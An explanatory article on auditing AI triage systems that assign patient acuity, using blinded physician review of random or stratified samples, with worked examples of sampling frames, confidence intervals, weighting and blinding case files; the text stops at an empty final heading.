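# Auditing deployed clinical AI by blinded physician review of random samples

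## What the audit measures and why other checks miss it

Acuity is how urgently a patient needs care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually assigns it within minutes of arrival, as one of three to five levels. Staff use the level to decide who sees a doctor immediately, who waits and who can go home. In some services, an AI system now assigns or proposes the level. The system makes a great many decisions, and for many of them nobody records the correct level.

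In an audit by blinded physician review, the hospital draws a small random sample of patient encounters every week or month. Physicians read each record and assign an acuity level without seeing the AI's level. The level they settle on, under stated rules, is the reference acuity. The hospital compares it with the AI's level to estimate how often the system is wrong and whether it is getting worse. The audit is one form of post-deployment surveillance, which means all checking of a system's safety and performance after it enters use. Few published audits have used this method on a live system that assigns acuity, so the case for it rests mostly on related kinds of review and on sampling theory.

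### What counts as an error

Under-triage means assigning a level less urgent than the patient needed, and over-triage means assigning one more urgent. The most serious form of under-triage is the missed emergency, in which a patient who needed immediate emergency care was assigned a less urgent level.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman types into her clinic's online triage tool that she has felt sick and sweaty since breakfast and has an ache between her shoulder blades. The tool tells her to rest at home. A physician reading the same words would want an electrocardiogram within minutes, because a heart attack can cause these symptoms, so the tool has missed an emergency. If she had instead reported only a muscle strain from lifting boxes, and the tool had sent her to the emergency department, it would have over-triaged her. Both judgments are based on what she needed given what she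 reported, so she needed the electrocardiogram even if the result is normal.

In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues used these definitions to calculate rates. They work at Verily Life Sciences, which makes the assistant they tested. The assistant directs adults with symptoms to immediate care, non-urgent follow-up or self-care. Panels of physicians who could not see its output judged 772 synthetic cases, and the most common answer for each case became the reference.

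| Error | Cases | Rate | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed immediate care, got a lower level | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | under 5% |
| Needed non-urgent follow-up, got self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | under 15% |
| Got a more urgent level than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | under 30% |

The assistant failed on both kinds of under-triage and passed on over-triage. Each rate is calculated only over the patients to whom that error could happen. Dividing the 84 under-triaged cases by all 770 usable cases gives 10.9%, but that figure changes with the mix of patients, even if the assistant gets no better or worse. The study tested the assistant before deployment, on simulated patients and with urgent cases deliberately over-represented, so its rates may not hold in a live service.

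### Where AI assigns acuity

AI can assign acuity in emergency departments, online and telephone triage, patient message sorting, and imaging worklists, where software moves a suspicious scan up the radiologist's queue. Documentation of live use is uneven.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites KATE, a system that reads emergency department triage records and assigns a level. In a 2021 evaluation on 729 records that clinicians had reviewed, KATE under-triaged 9.7% of patients, compared with 19.8% for nurses. This older comparison on reviewed records shows what the system could do, not how a running service performs. A 2023 imaging study described in the same review comes closer to showing that. It examined an approved tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, on CT scans. With the tool ordering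 the worklist, the time to detection fell from 7,714 minutes to 87, and missed cases fell from 44.8% to 2.6%.

For online triage and patient messages, the national figures measure only how many hospitals use AI tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey in which 32% of US hospitals had a patient-facing chatbot and 42% used AI to generate messages in the patient portal. The survey listed sixteen uses of AI, but neither triage nor ranking incoming messages by urgency was among them. It therefore counts a chatbot that books appointments the same as one that tells a man with chest pain to stay at home, and neither percentage shows that any hospital has a live system that assigns acuity.

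### The missing label

The woman with the aching back closes the app and lies down. By evening she is worse and goes to an emergency department in a different hospital system, where a cardiologist treats her for a heart attack. The clinic's record still ends at "rest at home", so it looks the same as the record of someone who got better.

In machine learning, the correct answer for a case is called its label. Labels are missing here, and not at random. Patients the AI ranks as urgent get examined, scanned and diagnosed, so over-triage tends to come to light. Patients it ranks low go home, so the hospital can miss the errors among them. Suppose 1,000 patients go home in a month and 20 of them needed emergency care. If five return to the same hospital, it measures a miss rate of 0.5%, although the true rate is 2%. If a competitor then opens an emergency department across the street and only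 two return, the measured rate drops to 0.2%, and the system appears to have improved.

This problem doesn't affect all clinical AI. For example, a laboratory test can settle whether a patient had COVID-19. Conteh and colleagues describe a chest X-ray tool for COVID-19 that scored above 0.95 on public datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 19 weeks of use across several hospitals, it scored about 0.70. Researchers could measure that drop because they had diagnoses to compare the tool's results with, but no laboratory test can determine a patient's acuity level.

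### What the other checks can and cannot pick up

Hospitals have cheaper ways of watching an AI system than paying physicians to reread charts, and each of them is worth having.

An incident report depends on someone noticing harm, suspecting the AI and filling in a form. Reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, and they include the detail needed to fix them. But at the woman's clinic, staff have nothing to notice. A count of reports also has no denominator, and it rises when staff become more willing to report. Many hospitals may not even have a form. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health-policy institute, describes an urgent need for health systems to develop processes for identifying and tracking safety events tied to AI.

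Overrides, where a clinician changes the AI's level, are faster and more plentiful. They show where clinicians disagree with the system, but only if a clinician sees the case before the patient acts on the advice, and an override can itself be a mistake. When there is no override, the level may be correct, or nobody may have questioned it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to an algorithm even when one's own judgment would have been correct, and cites mammography experiments in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience.

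Outcome data, such as deaths, intensive-care admissions and return visits, are strong evidence when available. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before any independent evaluation. When researchers compared its alerts with outcomes across 38,455 hospitalizations, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not recognised this in daily use because they saw alerts one patient at a time. Those patients were in hospital, where a diagnosis could reach the chart. The label problem returns for patients who go home, because their diagnoses may never be recorded. Outcomes also measure something somewhat different from what the audit measures, since a patient can need an emergency work-up and turn out to be fine, or can deteriorate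 from something no one could have suspected at triage.

Monitoring input data is attractive because it needs no labels. Software compares this month's patients with last month's by age, complaint, missing vital signs and so on, and raises a flag when the pattern shifts. A flag means that the system is working on unfamiliar data, but the levels it assigns may still be right. A software update can also introduce errors without raising a flag, because it can change the AI's answers while the patients stay the same.

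Vendor dashboards can show volumes, response times and the share of patients at each level, possibly across many customers, which no single hospital could do. They can show whether the AI was right only where the vendor has a correct answer to compare with, and the vendor has no better way than the hospital to learn about the woman's heart attack. The vendor also decides when the software changes. Digital Health Insights reports an argument by Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, that AI components will soon be in nearly every product a health system buys and update on the vendor's schedule, and that no health system can monitor them all. Language models are also harder to monitor because standard metrics are hard to apply to generated text. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) lists structured clinician review among the early strategies for such tools and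 says best practices are still being developed.

### What random selection and blinding add

All five checks examine cases that are not typical of the rest, a problem that random selection avoids. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 encounters in a month and under-triages 300 of them, or 3%. Staff report 12 suspicious cases, and ten turn out to be real errors. Those ten are useful to know about, but neither their number nor their share of the reported cases (83%) can be used to estimate the 3% error rate. A random sample of 400 encounters would contain about 12 of the 300 errors, giving an estimate of about 3%.

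A rate estimated from a random sample is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the hospital could have drawn equals the true rate. Any one sample can still give a rate that is too high or too low, by a margin that depends on the sample's size. Sampling theory establishes this without a clinical trial, provided the hospital draws from a complete list of encounters. If the list leaves out patients who abandoned the chat halfway, the estimate doesn't cover them. The hospital may also sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as it weights the results to correct for this.

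Blinding keeps the physician's judgment independent of the AI's. The mammography experiments suggest that a physician who sees the AI's answer, "self-care", before reading about the aching back would drift toward that answer. This anchoring would hide disagreements and make the measured error rate too low. Those experiments tested readers interpreting images, so the size of the effect in an acuity audit is unknown. The Verily study had blinded and unblinded parts, and ratings were more favourable in the unblinded part. But physicians rated different outputs in each part, so the difference does not measure anchoring.

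The random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the AI disagrees with the reference acuity, but the physicians who set that reference can still be wrong, even when blinded. The reference also depends on rules that someone chose. At Verily, ties between physicians generally went to the more urgent level. That choice is defensible for safety, but it means the study counted more under-triage and less over-triage than it would have if ties had gone to the less urgent level.

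### How many hospitals monitor at all

Among US hospitals using predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some models after go-live, and 58% had done so for all or most of them. A further 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% that reported no monitoring. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the federal brief on a survey by the American Hospital Association. Conteh and colleagues write that only 58.1% of US hospitals performed post-implementation monitoring in 2024, but that figure almost certainly counts only the hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. They took it from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025), in which Huang, Lyu and colleagues calculated it from the same survey and only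 for hospitals that had adopted machine learning.

The 79% figure is a lenient measure of surveillance, because a hospital could qualify by evaluating one model once. The questionnaire asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data, and one item was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". That item did not require repeated checks, physician review or random samples. It also did not cover drift, a change in the error rate over time, although Conteh and colleagues add that most of the monitoring hospitals lacked continuous drift detection. Hospitals reported on themselves, typically through the chief information officer, and 51% of them responded. Abdelqader and colleagues state, without giving a figure, that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and this claim and the 79% figure could both be true.

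Monitoring was also more common among hospitals in multi-hospital systems (62%) than among independent hospitals (38%). These figures appear to use the stricter all-or-most measure.

No newer figures replace these. Richwine and colleagues report on AI adoption, sources and uses in the 2025 round, but not on monitoring. They found generative AI in 77% of hospitals, more than double the 2024 rate. The 2024 monitoring question covered only machine learning and other predictive models. The national monitoring figure therefore predates most hospital use of the technology behind chatbots and drafted messages. The American Hospital Association (2026) is again asking about AI adoption and use in this year's questionnaire. A smaller 2026 survey of 25 health-system executives, summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, found that 92% of their organizations evaluate third-party AI before deployment,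 by widely varying methods, but this figure does not cover what happens after deployment.

There is less research on live monitoring than the survey answers might suggest. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after development and included eighteen studies or reports. Only some of these followed a system in live use, while others ran a model silently alongside care, tested monitoring methods or examined governance. The team judged the direct live evidence to be limited, concentrated in high-income settings and weighted towards radiology. An earlier paper, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), mapped 25 reviews and found that the literature consistently recommends monitoring but that mature evidence from systems in routine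 care remains sparse. The two papers share three authors and used the same databases, so their findings are not fully independent. The search for primary studies also excluded preprints, vendor documents and hospitals' own reports, so it would miss a quality department that audits its triage tool every month and files the results internally. The shortage of published audits therefore doesn't prove that audits are rare.

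## Drawing the sample

A hypothetical online triage service handles 10,000 encounters a month. Its AI sends 500 patients to emergency care, tells 2,500 to be seen within 48 hours and 4,000 within weeks, and recommends self-care to the other 3,000. The clinic that runs the service can afford 300 physician reviews a month for its main audit, which samples only from the 9,500 encounters in which the AI did not send the patient to emergency care.

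The clinic will probably have to design the audit itself. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan. Most of the statistical methods the audit needs are decades old, and the worked examples come from offline tests of AI models and from other kinds of quality control.

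### The question

The clinic mainly wants to know what share of the 9,500 patients the AI under-triaged. It leaves out the 500 patients sent to emergency care because no level is more urgent, so the AI cannot have under-triaged them.

A clinic could instead measure, as the Verily study did, the share of patients needing emergency care whom the AI missed. It would then also have to review patients the AI sent to emergency care. Suppose 400 of the 500 patients sent to emergency care needed it, and so did 100 of the other 9,500. The AI missed 20% of the emergencies, but missed emergencies make up only about 1% of the 9,500. If one clinic reports 1% and another reports 20%, their systems may be identical and only the measures different.

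### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the full list of encounters the clinic samples from. It should come from the AI system's own log, because a patient who received self-care advice may have no entry in the medical record or the billing system. Each month, staff compare the number of encounters in the frame with the number in the log and explain any gap. They remove test accounts and duplicates under written rules set before the draw.

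The audit also needs a rule for abandoned encounters. If a patient closes the chat after reading "self-care", she has received a level, so her encounter belongs in the sampling frame. A patient who gives up halfway through the questions has no level to review, but she may have stopped because she was too ill to type. The invented service's 10,000 encounters all reached a level, and the clinic lists unfinished ones separately, reports their number and has a physician read a few. If the number of unfinished encounters doubles, the service may be failing more people even though the error rate among finished encounters hasn't changed.

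Overridden encounters stay in the sampling frame, with both the AI's triage level and the clinician's recorded. Suppose the AI under-triages 190 of the 9,500 patients, and nurses correct 60 of those errors before the patient acts. The AI's error rate is 2.0%, while 1.4% of patients leave with a level that is too low. Both numbers are useful. If the clinic dropped the overridden encounters, it would lose the 60 errors its nurses had already found, nearly a third of the AI's total. These rules for abandoned and overridden encounters follow from sampling logic, and no published audit of live triage seems to have tested them.

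### The unit and the interval

Every encounter in the invented service belongs to a different patient, but in a real service, a man with recurring stomach pain might use the tool eight times in a month. An audit of the AI should normally count encounters, because that measures the AI's decisions, while counting patients measures how many people it put at risk. If the AI changes its advice during a chat, the audit should judge the last level the patient saw.

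Eight encounters with the same person provide less information than eight encounters with different people, so repeat users complicate the margin of error. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated samples in which one person had written several texts. The usual margins of error were reliable only after she adjusted the calculation for the smaller amount of independent information.

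The clinic can also reduce the problem when it draws the sample, by sorting the list by patient, picking a random starting point and taking entries at a fixed spacing. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method, with the list sorted by system and case, in an offline audit of AI decisions on 300 hospital and benchmark cases. To get 75 of the 3,000 self-care encounters, the clinic would take every 40th entry, starting at a random position between 1 and 40. The man's eight entries would sit next to each other, so the sample could include at most one of them.

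Reviewing about 70 cases a week takes physicians as much time as reviewing 300 a month. Weekly draws reveal errors sooner and spread out the work, but 70 cases are too few to estimate a weekly error rate reliably. Even if a week's sample contained no errors, the true rate could be about 4%. The clinic should therefore draw cases weekly but estimate the error rate monthly, and expect the monthly rate to jump sometimes by chance. Each draw must cover the whole week, including nights and weekends, because the patients differ at those times.

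### Keeping the vendor and the clinic out of the draw

The vendor wants a low error rate, and the clinic often does too, but the sample can be biased even if nobody cheats. For example, a clerk who skips records that take a long time to open will remove the most complicated patients from the sample.

Someone independent of the vendor and the triage service's managers, such as a university statistician, should make the draw. At the end of the week, the statistician freezes the frame, stores a dated copy, and then chooses the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The same frame, seed and code always produce the same sample, so anyone can rerun the draw to check it. If the seed comes from a public lottery held after the freeze, the statistician can't try several seeds and keep the most flattering sample. Chen and colleagues stored their frame, seeds and sample list with their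 code, so others can check their draw in the same way. Because the draw happens after the AI has assigned its levels, the vendor can't give the audited patients special treatment.

A selected case stays in the sample even when its record is hard to read. Suppose the physicians cannot open 15 of the 300 records and find six errors in the other 285. The full sample then contains between six and 21 errors, or 2% to 7%. If the clinic replaced the 15 with easier records, it would report about 2%, and readers would not know that the error rate in the original sample could be as high as 7%.

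### What 300 reviews can show

The simplest design gives each of the 9,500 encounters the same chance of selection. Suppose the physicians review 300 and find six under-triaged patients, or 2.0%. A different sample of 300 might have contained three or ten. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

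The textbook confidence interval, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random sampling. Anglin found that this interval was among the least accurate in samples of 10 to 250. It is especially inaccurate when the rate is near 0% or 100%, and the under-triage rate in an audit will usually be near 0%.

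The Wilson interval handles low rates better. With an observed rate $\hat{p}$, a sample of $n$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The centre of this interval is roughly the error rate the clinic would get if it added four imaginary cases, two with errors and two without, which moves the interval away from zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval instead uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider.

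For six errors in 300, the Wald interval runs from 0.4% to 3.6%, the Wilson interval from 0.9% to 4.3%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. The upper end matters most for safety, and it corresponds to about 340 patients a month with Wald and about 410 with Wilson. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes in small AI evaluations. Clopper-Pearson is also a sound choice, as long as the clinic chooses its method before it sees the results.

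If the physicians find no errors, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, a failure that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns about. The clinic can instead calculate the highest true error rate at which a sample with no errors would still be plausible. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that all 300 cases are correct is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* does for side effects in small trials, gives an upper limit of 0.99%.

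The rule of three gives almost the same answer without a calculator. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if a sample of more than 30 contains no events, the upper 95% limit is about three divided by the sample size. For 300 cases that is 1%, so the AI in the invented service could have under-triaged about 95 patients in a month when the physicians found nothing wrong. This limit is one-sided, with all of the 5% risk of error at the upper end. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval splits that risk between both ends, and its upper limit is 1.2%.

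### Stratified sampling and weights

If every case had an equal chance of being drawn, about 79 of the 300 would come from the 48-hour level, though in some months it might be 65 or 95. The clinic may want more, because patients at this level are often close to needing emergency care. In a stratified sample, the clinic draws separately from each level (stratum) and decides how many cases to take from each. Here it takes 150 cases from the 48-hour level and 75 from each of the others.

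| AI's level | Encounters | Reviewed | Under-triaged in sample | Encounters per review | Estimated under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours | 2,500 | 150 | 6 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Within weeks | 4,000 | 75 | 1 | 53.3 | 53 |
| Self-care | 3,000 | 75 | 1 | 40.0 | 40 |
| Total | 9,500 | 300 | 8 | | 193 |

The physicians found eight errors in 300 cases, a raw rate of 2.7%. This overestimates the overall error rate because half of the sample came from the level with the most errors. To correct for this, the clinic weights each reviewed case by the number of encounters it represents. An error at the 48-hour level counts for about 17 patients, and an error in self-care counts for 40. The total is 193 patients out of 9,500, or 2.0%.

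As a formula, the weighted rate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

where $N_h$ is the number of encounters at level $h$, $N$ is the total and $\hat{p}_h$ is the error rate in the sample from that level. The weights depend only on how many encounters there were and how many the clinic drew. They correct for the uneven draw however uneven it was, provided that every encounter had some chance of selection.

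The Wilson formula doesn't apply directly to a weighted rate. Chen and colleagues calculate the sampling error within each stratum, combine the results using the weights, and transform the scale so that the interval can't fall below zero. For the invented service, their method gives an interval of 0.9% to 4.4%, or roughly 90 to 420 patients a month. Even this interval understates the clinic's uncertainty, because two of the three levels contributed only one error each.

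Stratifying also changes the limit given by the rule of three. If the 300 stratified cases had contained no errors, the limit would be about 160 patients instead of 95, because the hidden errors could all be at the "within weeks" level, where each review represents 53 encounters (3 × 53 ≈ 160). Reviewing more cases from one level gives the clinic a weaker guarantee about the others.

### Dividing the reviews among the levels

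Proportional allocation gives each level the same share of reviews as it has of encounters, which here means 79, 126 and 95 reviews. Neyman allocation gives more reviews to large levels and to levels where the results vary most. When error rates are low, results vary most in the levels with the highest error rates. If the rates in the table were the true ones, Neyman allocation would assign 114, 106 and 80 reviews.

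The choice of allocation has little effect on the precision of the overall rate. The standard error is 0.77 percentage points under Neyman allocation and 0.80 under proportional allocation, the clinic's split of 150, 75 and 75, or an unstratified sample. The clinic's split is therefore worthwhile only if the clinic wants to know more about the 48-hour level. There is also a case for sampling more from self-care, where errors are least likely to come to light later.

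Neyman allocation also depends on error rates that the clinic doesn't know when it starts. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating the variation in each stratum would take many reviews. A new audit can start with proportional allocation and adjust it using results from earlier months.

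The clinic shouldn't change the allocation partway through a month. Suppose the first 20 self-care reviews turn up three errors, and the medical director asks for 50 more self-care cases. The request is sensible, but if the clinic then averages all 70 cases together, chance results in the first 20 will have affected how much those cases count. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replaying evaluations of 19 question-answering systems for which every human rating was already available. When early ratings set the later quotas and all the ratings were pooled, the estimates were off by up to 1.8 percentage points, and 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. The clinic can still review the 50 extra cases as a targeted review, kept separate from the monthly estimate.

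### Small groups and over-triage

Suppose 475 of the 9,500 patients, or 5%, use the service in Spanish. An equal-chance sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. If none of the 15 was under-triaged, the true rate among Spanish speakers could still be as high as 18%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety the rule of three also applies to age and gender subgroups. By the same rule, the clinic needs at least 100 Spanish-language reviews with no under-triage to rule out a rate above 3%.

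The clinic can reach 100 reviews of Spanish speakers in a single month by making them a stratum and drawing more heavily from it, which leaves 200 reviews for the other 9,025 patients. Or it can wait seven months and pool the results. Pooling takes no reviews away from other patients, but if an update in the sixth month makes the Spanish version worse, the five good months before it will dilute the evidence. Drawing more heavily is the better choice for groups the clinic has particular reason to worry about.

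Stratifying by every group at once leaves few reviews in each stratum. Three levels, four age bands and two languages make 24 strata, with about 12 reviews each. Chen and colleagues took at least two cases from every stratum that had two. Two is the minimum for calculating sampling error, but two cases provide almost no information about the stratum itself. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they divided 100 human ratings among 40 strata, 30 of which received only two. Their overall estimate was more accurate when they used half as many score bins.

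Over-triage at the top level needs a small separate sample, because the main audit leaves out the 500 patients sent to emergency care. Without this sample, simply sending more people to hospital could lower the AI's under-triage rate and look like an improvement. If physicians review 50 of the 500 and judge that ten could safely have waited, the over-triage rate is 20%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 33%. A sample of 50 is large enough to detect that half of the emergency referrals are unnecessary, but not a rise from 20% to 25%. The main sample already covers over-triage at the 48-hour and "within weeks" levels, because physicians assign a level to every case they read.

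### Fixed percentages and fixed counts

Many quality programmes review a fixed percentage of cases. In the English diabetic eye screening programme, human graders look for disease in photographs of the retina, and a second grader checks a percentage of the images in which the first grader saw no disease (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015, *The management of grading quality*). A fixed percentage is easy to explain, and the number of reviews grows with the number of cases.

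Precision depends far more on the number of reviews than on the percentage of encounters reviewed. A 3% audit of a clinic with 1,000 eligible encounters gives 30 reviews, and if none of them finds an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. In a network with 100,000 encounters, the same percentage gives 3,000 reviews and lowers that limit to 0.1%, which may be more precision than the network needs. Reviewing a large share of all encounters does narrow the interval somewhat, by about 16% for 300 reviews out of 1,000 but by less than 2% for 300 out of 9,500.

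The eye screening guidance uses counts when it tests individual graders. It starts from 218 image sets a year, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a grader who catches only 80% of the serious disease when a good one catches 95%. The number is 254 under slightly stricter assumptions, and it rises to 479 if the test must also detect graders who catch 85%. Auditors of a triage service can set their number the same way, by choosing the error rate they need to detect and calculating the count from it. They should revisit the count when volume changes. If the invented service doubled in size, 300 clean reviews would still give a limit of 1%, but 1% would then be 190 patients.

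### Getting more from few reviews

Physician time is expensive, but computers can read all 9,500 encounters cheaply. Several methods combine physician review with automated reading. Each can introduce its own bias, and researchers have tested them mostly outside live clinical care.

#### Sharpening the estimate with predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's guesses about every encounter to correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose a second AI model reads all 9,500 encounters and flags 4% as probably under-triaged. The random sample of 300 should then contain about 12 flagged cases, but it happens to contain 15, or 5%. The physicians find six real errors, or 2.0%. Since the sample has more suspicious cases than it should, 2.0% is probably a little high. The correction is

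$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the physicians' error rate, $\bar{g}$ is the share of cases that the model flagged, and $\lambda$ sets how far to trust the model. In earlier months about a third of flagged cases proved to be real errors, so the clinic has set $\lambda$ to one third. The estimate becomes 2.0% + ⅓ × (4% − 5%), or about 1.7%.

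*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model's predictions are biased, because the physicians' reviews also measure the model's errors. Bias can enter when the clinic chooses $\lambda$ from the same reviews that it uses to correct the estimate, and with only six errors to base the choice on, the chosen value may also be erratic.

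The gain is modest when errors are rare. In this example, the flag catches two thirds of the errors, and a third of the cases it flags are errors, so 300 reviews with the correction are about as precise as 380 without it. Stratification can capture much of the same information. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combined stratification with prediction-powered inference and reported considerably better estimates than from prediction-powered inference alone. Liu and colleagues found that when the sample was already divided into ten strata by the model's score, the best possible fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a plain weighted average, which is also easier to explain to a hospital board.

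#### Reviewing doubtful cases more often

The clinic can also use the model's scores to decide which cases to draw. Suppose the model marks 300 of the 3,000 self-care encounters as doubtful. The clinic randomly draws 30 of those (one in 10) and 45 of the other 2,700 (one in 60) for review. Each error found among the doubtful cases then counts as 10 errors, and each error found among the rest counts as 60. The weighted estimate is unbiased because the clinic knows each case's chance of being drawn.

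Whether it is more precise than a plain random draw depends on how well the model's scores identify errors. If the AI under-triaged 40 self-care patients and 30 of them are among the doubtful cases, the standard error falls from 39 patients to 29. If the scores don't help identify errors and the 40 are spread evenly, it rises to 46.

Results on real data were also mixed. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon compared sampling methods on six datasets where the models' error rates ranged from 0.4% to 19%. With 50 reviews on a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while combining scores with strata did 1.65 times as well. On a dataset of handwritten digits, scores alone beat the combination.

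The most dangerous errors are those the model makes with high confidence. In one system that Liu and colleagues studied, the top group of answers had near-perfect scores, so the allocation rule cut that group's reviews from 25 to five, although people had rejected 23% of its answers. The estimate was still unbiased, but its mean squared error rose by 72%.

The sample becomes biased when some cases have no chance of review. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a model score whether each case had enough evidence for a diagnosis. In a retrospective test on 551 acute-care cases, the lower-scoring half contained 96.6% of the misdiagnoses. Sending that half to clinicians is a good way to protect patients, but it would fail as an audit because nobody would check the other half. The study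 also found that missing scans and unusual forms of disease produced more wrong diagnoses with high scores, so errors in the unchecked half could increase without the audit detecting them.

#### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's decisions. INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) proposes a triage tool in which several judges would regularly check a stratified sample and send the cases with high disagreement to clinicians. The tool has not been tested live, and its prototype ran only on 100 cases from an emergency medicine handbook. The design would find errors, but it can't estimate how many there are, because language models can make the same mistakes. If the triage model and all the judges mistake "sick and sweaty since breakfast" for a stomach bug, the case won't go to a clinician because they agree.

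Chen and colleagues show a safer way to use a judge. Their judge graded every decision, but they used its grades only to form strata. They sampled more heavily from the cases the judge flagged than from those it didn't, drew from both groups at known rates, and based their estimate on physicians' ratings. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, more than double the physicians' weighted rate of 23.5%.

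The physicians must be blinded to the judge's answers as well as the triage AI's, since either could anchor them. Chen and colleagues hid the judge's grades and shuffled cases from all the strata together before handing them out. The clinic should do the same with its 300 cases.

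## Reviewing cases blind and staffing the review

This month's 300 cases include the 58-year-old woman with the ache between her shoulder blades, whom the AI told to rest at home. Before any physician reads her case, the clinic has to decide what to put in the file. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from offline tests of AI triage and one audit of AI note-taking.

### Building the file

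The file should contain only what the AI had when it decided. If the woman finished her chat at 11:42, the physicians get her answers, her age and whatever the AI had read from her medical record by then.

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to Sentinel, an AI agent built by their company, AnsibleHealth. Sentinel sorts patients' home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency. The researchers tested it on past readings and attached the original time of the reading to every database query, so the AI could not see later entries. The clinicians who judged the same readings worked from summaries prepared in advance, while the AI searched the records itself. If a clinician missed an emergency, the summary may have left out the detail needed to recognize it. The clinic can avoid this problem by saving a copy of everything the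 AI receives at each decision.

Sometimes the AI lacks information that the clinic has. For example, the woman's old chart might list a coronary stent, but the AI has no access to the chart. Physicians who reviewed her case knowing about the stent would be judging the whole service. This audit judges only the AI, so the stent is left out of the file they review, although the clinic will want to know that its AI can't see old charts.

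The AI may also have asked too few questions for reviewers to judge the case. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *AcuityBench*, a set of 914 written cases for testing how well AI models judge acuity. They excluded 76 conversations that were too vague or not in English, including one that consisted only of "infant crying 2 hours". A triage service can't exclude such a chat from its audit, because its AI will already have given the parents an acuity level. Reviewers therefore need an "insufficient information" option, and the clinic should report how often they use it. A rise could mean that the AI has started ending chats too early.

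### Removing the AI's level

Staff delete the self-care label and the advice to rest at home. Other entries can reveal the urgency level indirectly. A nurse may have written "app advised self-care", and in an emergency department a three-hour wait suggests that the patient was assigned a low urgency level. Most of these entries were made after the decision, so the 11:42 cut-off removes them.

The chat itself is harder to blind. If the AI wrote "That sounds like a strained muscle" before its next question, the physician can guess its conclusion. To avoid this, staff can turn the chat into a plain list of questions and answers. Some AcuityBench cases kept the AI's side of the conversation, and physicians were instructed to judge the clinical situation and not what the AI had said. Few people can reliably ignore something they have just read, so deleting the AI's comments is safer. Linzmayer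 and colleagues edited 13 short case descriptions to remove phrases such as "presents to the emergency room", because the setting hints at the urgency.

The sample can also reveal the level the AI chose. The clinic's main audit excludes patients the AI sent to emergency care, so a physician who knows this also knows that the AI chose a lower level for every patient in the sample. The clinic should mix in the 50 emergency referrals it draws to measure over-triage.

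To test the blinding, the clinic can ask physicians to guess the AI's level after they have recorded their own. A correct guess means little when the physician and the AI agree, since a physician who thinks a patient needs self-care will usually guess that the AI chose self-care too. But if physicians often guess correctly in cases where they disagree with the AI, something in the files is probably revealing the AI's level.

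### Hiding the outcome

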